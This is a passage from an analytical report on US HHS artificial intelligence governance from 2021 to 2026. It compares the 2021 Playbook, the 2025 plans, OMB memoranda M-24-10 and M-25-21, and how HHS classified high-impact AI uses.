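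The results for inventories were not much better. The researchers looked for them at up to 220 agencies and found that roughly half or more had not published one, including some that demonstrably used machine learning and so had something to report. The published inventories were inconsistent in quality.

Lawrence and colleagues blamed a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leadership, along with vague instructions. The orders did not make clear which agencies and sub-agencies had to comply or what it meant if an agency said nothing, so an agency with no AI could look the same from outside as one that had ignored the order. The researchers recommended that future mandates name the agencies they cover and explain how to interpret silence, and that Congress pay for more technical staff. Mek's requests for money and staff suggest that HHS had the same shortages, even though its regulatory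 plan was among the best.

The audit relied on public documents, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed work that agencies kept internal. If the law requires an agency to publish an inventory by a certain date and a careful search finds none, the agency has most likely broken the rule, since a private inventory doesn't satisfy it. For internal duties, such as reviewing existing systems or reporting to the Secretary, finding nothing is much weaker evidence that the agency failed to comply. The 40% figure is therefore best read as the share of requirements that an outsider could confirm had been met, and the true share was probably somewhat higher.

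A published document is also only limited evidence of what HHS did in practice. HHS could list a system in its inventory without having tested it properly, or file an excellent regulatory plan and not carry it out.

### Did anyone use the Playbook?

HHS tried to spread the Playbook. Mek presented it at the January 2022 event, alongside speakers from organisations such as the Department of Veterans Affairs, Canada Health Infoway and Britain's National Health Service. According to his slides, it should also "serve as a framework for future HHS policies" on buying, building and using AI. That goal was more ambitious than giving managers a set of checklists, and is easier to verify later.

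The evidence on that goal is not encouraging. HHS wrote in the December 2025 Strategy that it had so far modelled its internal risk management guidance on a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards. NIST published its framework in January 2023, 16 months after the Playbook. The two overlap a good deal, and a division could follow NIST's framework and still use the Playbook's four reviews. But HHS apparently did not build its later risk guidance around the Playbook's scoring system, and it was probably right not to, given that system's weaknesses.

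It is harder to tell whether the Playbook changed any particular project. The best evidence would be a record of a review in which leaders declined a system, or made a team fix it, because of a Playbook check. Neither Mek's slides nor the 2024 inventory total provides such a record. Even a well-run project at CMS would be weak evidence, because its staff may have followed CMS's own playbook instead.

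## What the 2025 plans kept and changed

HHS wrote its next department-wide plan because a different president, Joe Biden, ordered one. His Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, gave the HHS Secretary 90 days to set up an AI Task Force and the Task Force a year to write a strategic plan for AI in health and human services. Working groups drafted the *Strategic Plan for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health, Human Services* (2025), which HHS released shortly before Biden left office. The December 2025 Strategy followed within a year.

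### Familiar headings

Each of the January 2025 Plan's four goals matches one of the four focus areas of 2021. The December 2025 Strategy has five pillars, and four of them cover much the same ground again:

| 2021 focus area | January 2025 goal | December 2025 pillar |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation and research | Health AI innovation and adoption | Health research and reproducibility |
| Ethical and trustworthy use | Trustworthy development, ethical and responsible use | Governance and risk management for public trust |
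| Shared tools | Democratised technologies and resources | Infrastructure and platforms |
| Workforce and culture | AI-empowered workforces and organisation cultures | Workforce development and burden reduction |
| No equivalent | No separate goal, but chapters on care and public health | Modernised care and public health |

These headings are weak evidence that the later writers worked from the 2021 text. Ciesielski and Alterovitz found the same four themes across federal AI strategies, so anyone drafting one would probably have written a similar list.

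Citations would be better evidence, but they are missing from the two parts of the Plan where they would fit best. The chapter on internal operations cites Executive Order 13960 as the origin of the inventory, but not the 2021 Strategy or the Playbook. Appendix B lists federal policies that support responsible AI, including that order and M-21-06, and notes HHS's response to M-21-06. The Playbook would have belonged there too, since GovCIO Media reported in 2021 that HHS meant it to meet the requirements of both documents. But the appendix is only a selection of policies and regulations, and the Playbook was never a policy, so its absence may mean little.

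HHS also seems to have partly forgotten its early work. Its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024) described the department's AI Community of Practice as "new", although that name had already appeared in Mek's slides from January 2022. The January 2025 Plan dated the CAIO role to March 2021, three months after Mek took the job.

### From the department to the whole sector

The January 2025 Plan kept similar headings but covered more than the department itself. In 2021, the shared tools were for HHS's own divisions, but now HHS also wanted to help state, tribal and local governments and community organisations get access to AI. The workforce goal was widened to professionals throughout the sector, with AI as a possible remedy for staff shortages and burnout.

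This wider scope explains much of the difference in length between the Plan, at 198 pages, and the 2021 Strategy, at seven. HHS divided the Plan into seven domains. Five follow the department's missions: medical research, medical products, healthcare delivery, human services delivery and public health. The other two, cybersecurity and internal operations, support those five. The internal operations chapter, which covers HHS's own use of AI, is as long as the entire 2021 Strategy.

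HHS also began to address its role as a payer, which was a gap in the 2021 Strategy. It told CMS to decide when to cover AI-enabled care, and to use payment policy to make insurers and healthcare providers use AI responsibly. CMS's programmes cover about half of Americans, so this could matter more than many of the Plan's other actions. HHS still left "payer" out of the list of its roles in the introduction.

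The action plans are more specific than anything in the 2021 Strategy. For cybersecurity, HHS promised guidelines on keeping services running after an attack on an AI system and, in the longer term, new security requirements in its grants and contracts. But the Plan creates no rights or obligations and changes no existing requirements, according to a disclaimer at the front. HHS wrote only that it "could pursue" some of the actions.

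The Playbook came too early to cover generative AI properly, but the topic appears throughout the Plan's introduction and glossary. HHS had also started using generative AI in a pilot that summarised public comments on proposed rules. The glossary wrongly expands RAG, a technique in which a language model looks up information in a collection of documents before answering, as "reading comprehension and generation" instead of "retrieval-augmented generation".

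The legal definition of AI changed too. Executive Order 13960 used one from the 2019 defence authorisation act, which describes several kinds of system, such as those that learn from experience or perform tasks that require human-like perception. The Plan uses the definition in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people have set. This definition depends more on what a system does than on how it works, so a simple set of fixed rules may qualify. HHS added that its divisions might sometimes use other definitions, which would make their counts harder to compare.

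### FAVES and the six principles

For its approach to trust, HHS relied on the NIST risk management framework, a federal rule on transparency about algorithms in certified health software, and five principles known as FAVES:

| FAVES principle | Meaning | Closest Playbook principle |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | Outcomes show no prejudice or favouritism based on people's characteristics | Fair / impartial |
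| Appropriate | Outputs suit the particular context and population | None |
| Valid | Outputs are accurate on both internal and external data | Robust / reliable |
| Effective | The model has shown benefits in real-world conditions | None |
| Safe | The model has no known unacceptable risks, and its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks | Safe / secure, in part |

FAVES improves on the Playbook's list in some ways. It includes a test on external data, which is meant to catch models that do well on the data their developers collected but badly at another hospital. Its definition of "safe" also restores the comparison of benefits and risks that was in Executive Order 13960 but that HHS had left out of the Playbook's six definitions.

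But privacy, accountability and transparency all drop out. The likely reason is that FAVES describes a good model, whereas these three depend heavily on the organisation that runs it. A hospital could use a fair and accurate model on records it had no right to use, and nothing in the five definitions would rule that out. HHS acknowledged that the list was not exhaustive and dealt with the missing concerns elsewhere:

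- Privacy comes up in the cybersecurity chapter, where HHS noted that strict limits on sharing data can make it harder to find and reduce bias. Appendix B lists the main privacy rules for patients and research participants.
- Transparency rests mostly on the rule for certified health software.
- For accountability inside HHS, the internal operations chapter promises to document roles and "decision rights".

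The Playbook's six principles appear in the glossary, where HHS defined responsible AI as following principles such as fairness, transparency, accountability, safety, privacy and reliability, in the same order as the Playbook. The match suggests that HHS took the list from the Playbook, but HHS gave no source and Deloitte had published the same six principles in 2020, so the list's origin is unknown.

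### From advice to requirements

In *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, its memorandum M-24-10 of 28 March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget set minimum practices for any AI that affects people's rights or safety. These practices were mandatory for HHS divisions, unlike FAVES and the Playbook. In its compliance plan that September, HHS told the divisions to apply the practices by 1 December 2024 or stop using any system that did not meet them until it did.

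The Playbook already recommended much of this, including testing and monitoring, but it attached no consequences to skipping these practices. Under M-24-10, a division that skipped a required practice had to switch the system off unless it had a waiver from the CAIO or an extension from the budget office. HHS also made each division name a senior liaison for AI, which gave the CAIO's office a single contact in each.

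President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Memorandum M-25-21, which replaced M-24-10 on 3 April 2025, still required minimum practices but merged the categories of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one, "high-impact AI". An AI system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it and assess its impact. The agency must then monitor it, train the people who use it and, when appropriate, let those affected appeal to a human.

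Agencies had a year to comply. According to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, a CAIO may exempt small, short pilots and may waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or impede critical operations.

HHS has been slow to write its own procedure for waivers. In 2024 it planned to finish one during fiscal 2025. On the last day of that fiscal year, HHS promised in its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) to develop one through fiscal 2026. The new memorandum may explain some of the delay, but for at least a year HHS had the power to grant waivers without a finished procedure for doing so.

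### OneHHS

Deputy Secretary Jim O'Neill and Clark Minor issued the December 2025 Strategy on 30 September, according to its closing note, the same day as the compliance plan. HHS announced the Strategy in early December. The 20-page document is mostly about the department itself, so its scope is closer to that of the 2021 Strategy than to that of the January 2025 Plan.

The tone changed in 2025, when HHS complained of "red tape" and called for a "try-first" culture. It dropped FAVES and did not discuss bias in algorithms, though it promised civil rights protections in contracts. The word "fair" appears only as FAIR, an acronym for data that are findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable.

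Even so, HHS repeated a whole sentence from the January 2025 Plan in Minor's compliance plan eight months later. Biden's deputy secretary, Andrea Palm, had written that "our optimism is tempered with a deep sense of responsibility". Exact repetition is much better evidence of borrowing than a shared heading.

The main structural change is "OneHHS", the department's response to the "federated governance" it blamed for waste and poor sharing. HHS plans a shared "Commons" of data, computing power, models and places to test them. It may also choose the best tools for the whole department and retire weaker ones.

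An AI Governance Board oversees this. Under the compliance plan, the deputy secretary leads the board, its members are division leaders, and it is to oversee "all major decisions related to AI". The board first met in May 2024, under Biden. It sets priorities and oversees how the department carries them out, which is close to the job HHS gave the AI Council in 2021. The board has to meet only twice a year and the department has hundreds of AI uses, so most decisions presumably fall to the CAIO and to a separate group of senior AI leaders from the divisions.

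The CAIO's powers have changed more than the committee's. HHS now expects the CAIO, with the responsible officials, to certify a waiver for a high-impact system, pause the system or stop it. The 2021 Strategy gave no central official or body these powers.

Olsen (2026) reported in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that health organisations asked HHS to help them evaluate AI tools and to align its AI strategy across agencies. They were mainly concerned with how HHS deals with the sector, so their requests support consistent policy more than shared internal software.

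The case for the division-led design of 2021 is still good. FDA reviewers and refugee caseworkers need different tools, and a fault in a shared tool affects everyone who uses it. Pooling data is also in tension with the Playbook's privacy principle, under which an agency uses data only for its stated purpose. HHS wants AI-ready access to insurance claims, health records and human services data across the department, "where legally permissible", and how much it can pool will depend largely on how strictly its lawyers read that phrase.

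In practice, HHS has centralized only part of its AI work, and divisions can still buy or build tools for their own missions. Central control seems most justified for the minimum practices, since someone wrongly denied a benefit by an AI system needs the same protection whichever division runs it. There is less reason to make divisions with very different work use the same software.

HHS also listed possible measures of progress under each pillar, such as the share of high-impact systems with completed assessments. This improves on the 2021 strategy, but HHS set no targets, so almost any result could count as success.

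### The April 2026 deadline

HHS promised that its divisions would apply the minimum practices to high-impact AI by 3 April 2026 or stop using it. It is unclear whether they did. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies after the deadline for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had published compliance details for 90 deployed high-impact systems and had retired or pulled back four others. HHS did not reply and had not posted an updated inventory.

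HHS may have had very little to do to meet the deadline. Before it passed, FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* reported that the department had classified only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact and listed both as not yet deployed, so the deadline would not apply to them. The share was 59% at Veterans Affairs, 36% at the Justice Department and 23% at Homeland Security. One would expect a higher share at Veterans Affairs because it runs hospitals, but HHS also treats patients, and M-25-21 presumes that many health uses are high-impact.

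One of the two, an identity-checking tool, may already have been in use. CMS listed it as pre-deployment but wrote in the same entry that a contractor had started using it in 2024.

HHS decided that another 13 uses were not high-impact, even though M-25-21 presumes that uses of their kind are. One is a Palantir system that the Office of Refugee Resettlement uses to extract information about the parents of separated children from border agency records. HHS classed the system as safety-impacting in 2024 but later argued that it only extracts data and is not a principal basis for decisions.

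That is a plausible reading, since a tool that copies names into a database doesn't decide where a child goes. But a mistake could delay the search for a parent. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that such justifications are only two sentences long, and questioned whether agencies were reading the definition faithfully or using it to avoid safeguards.

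HHS planned a tool that would "do the first cut at scoring" essays for health scholarships, but did not even list it as presumed high-impact. This is harder to defend, because the tool in effect makes the decision if a low first score means that nobody reads the essay closely.

The Playbook's scoring system had the opposite fault, since it would have rated the Palantir system at least "high" just for handling personal data. That rating led mostly to recommendations, so a low threshold placed little burden on the divisions. The divisions now have a reason to avoid the high-impact label, because it requires substantial work and could lead to a system being shut down.

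### Which documents still apply

| Document | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 13960 (2020) | Apparently still in force; M-25-21 cites it |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
| M-24-10 (2024) | Replaced by M-25-21 |
| M-25-21 (2025) | In force and binding on HHS |
| Playbook (2021) | Never binding; no clear sign of formal withdrawal |
| January 2025 Plan | Never binding; no clear sign of formal withdrawal |
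| December 2025 Strategy | The department's current strategy |

The oldest order in the table has therefore outlasted the one that produced the January 2025 Plan. The Plan and the Playbook both lost their influence without HHS repealing them. The December 2025 Strategy mentions neither, and HHS's main AI web page links only to its current strategy work and the inventory. A project manager can still use the Playbook's checklists, but the practices in M-25-21 determine whether a high-impact system can stay in use.
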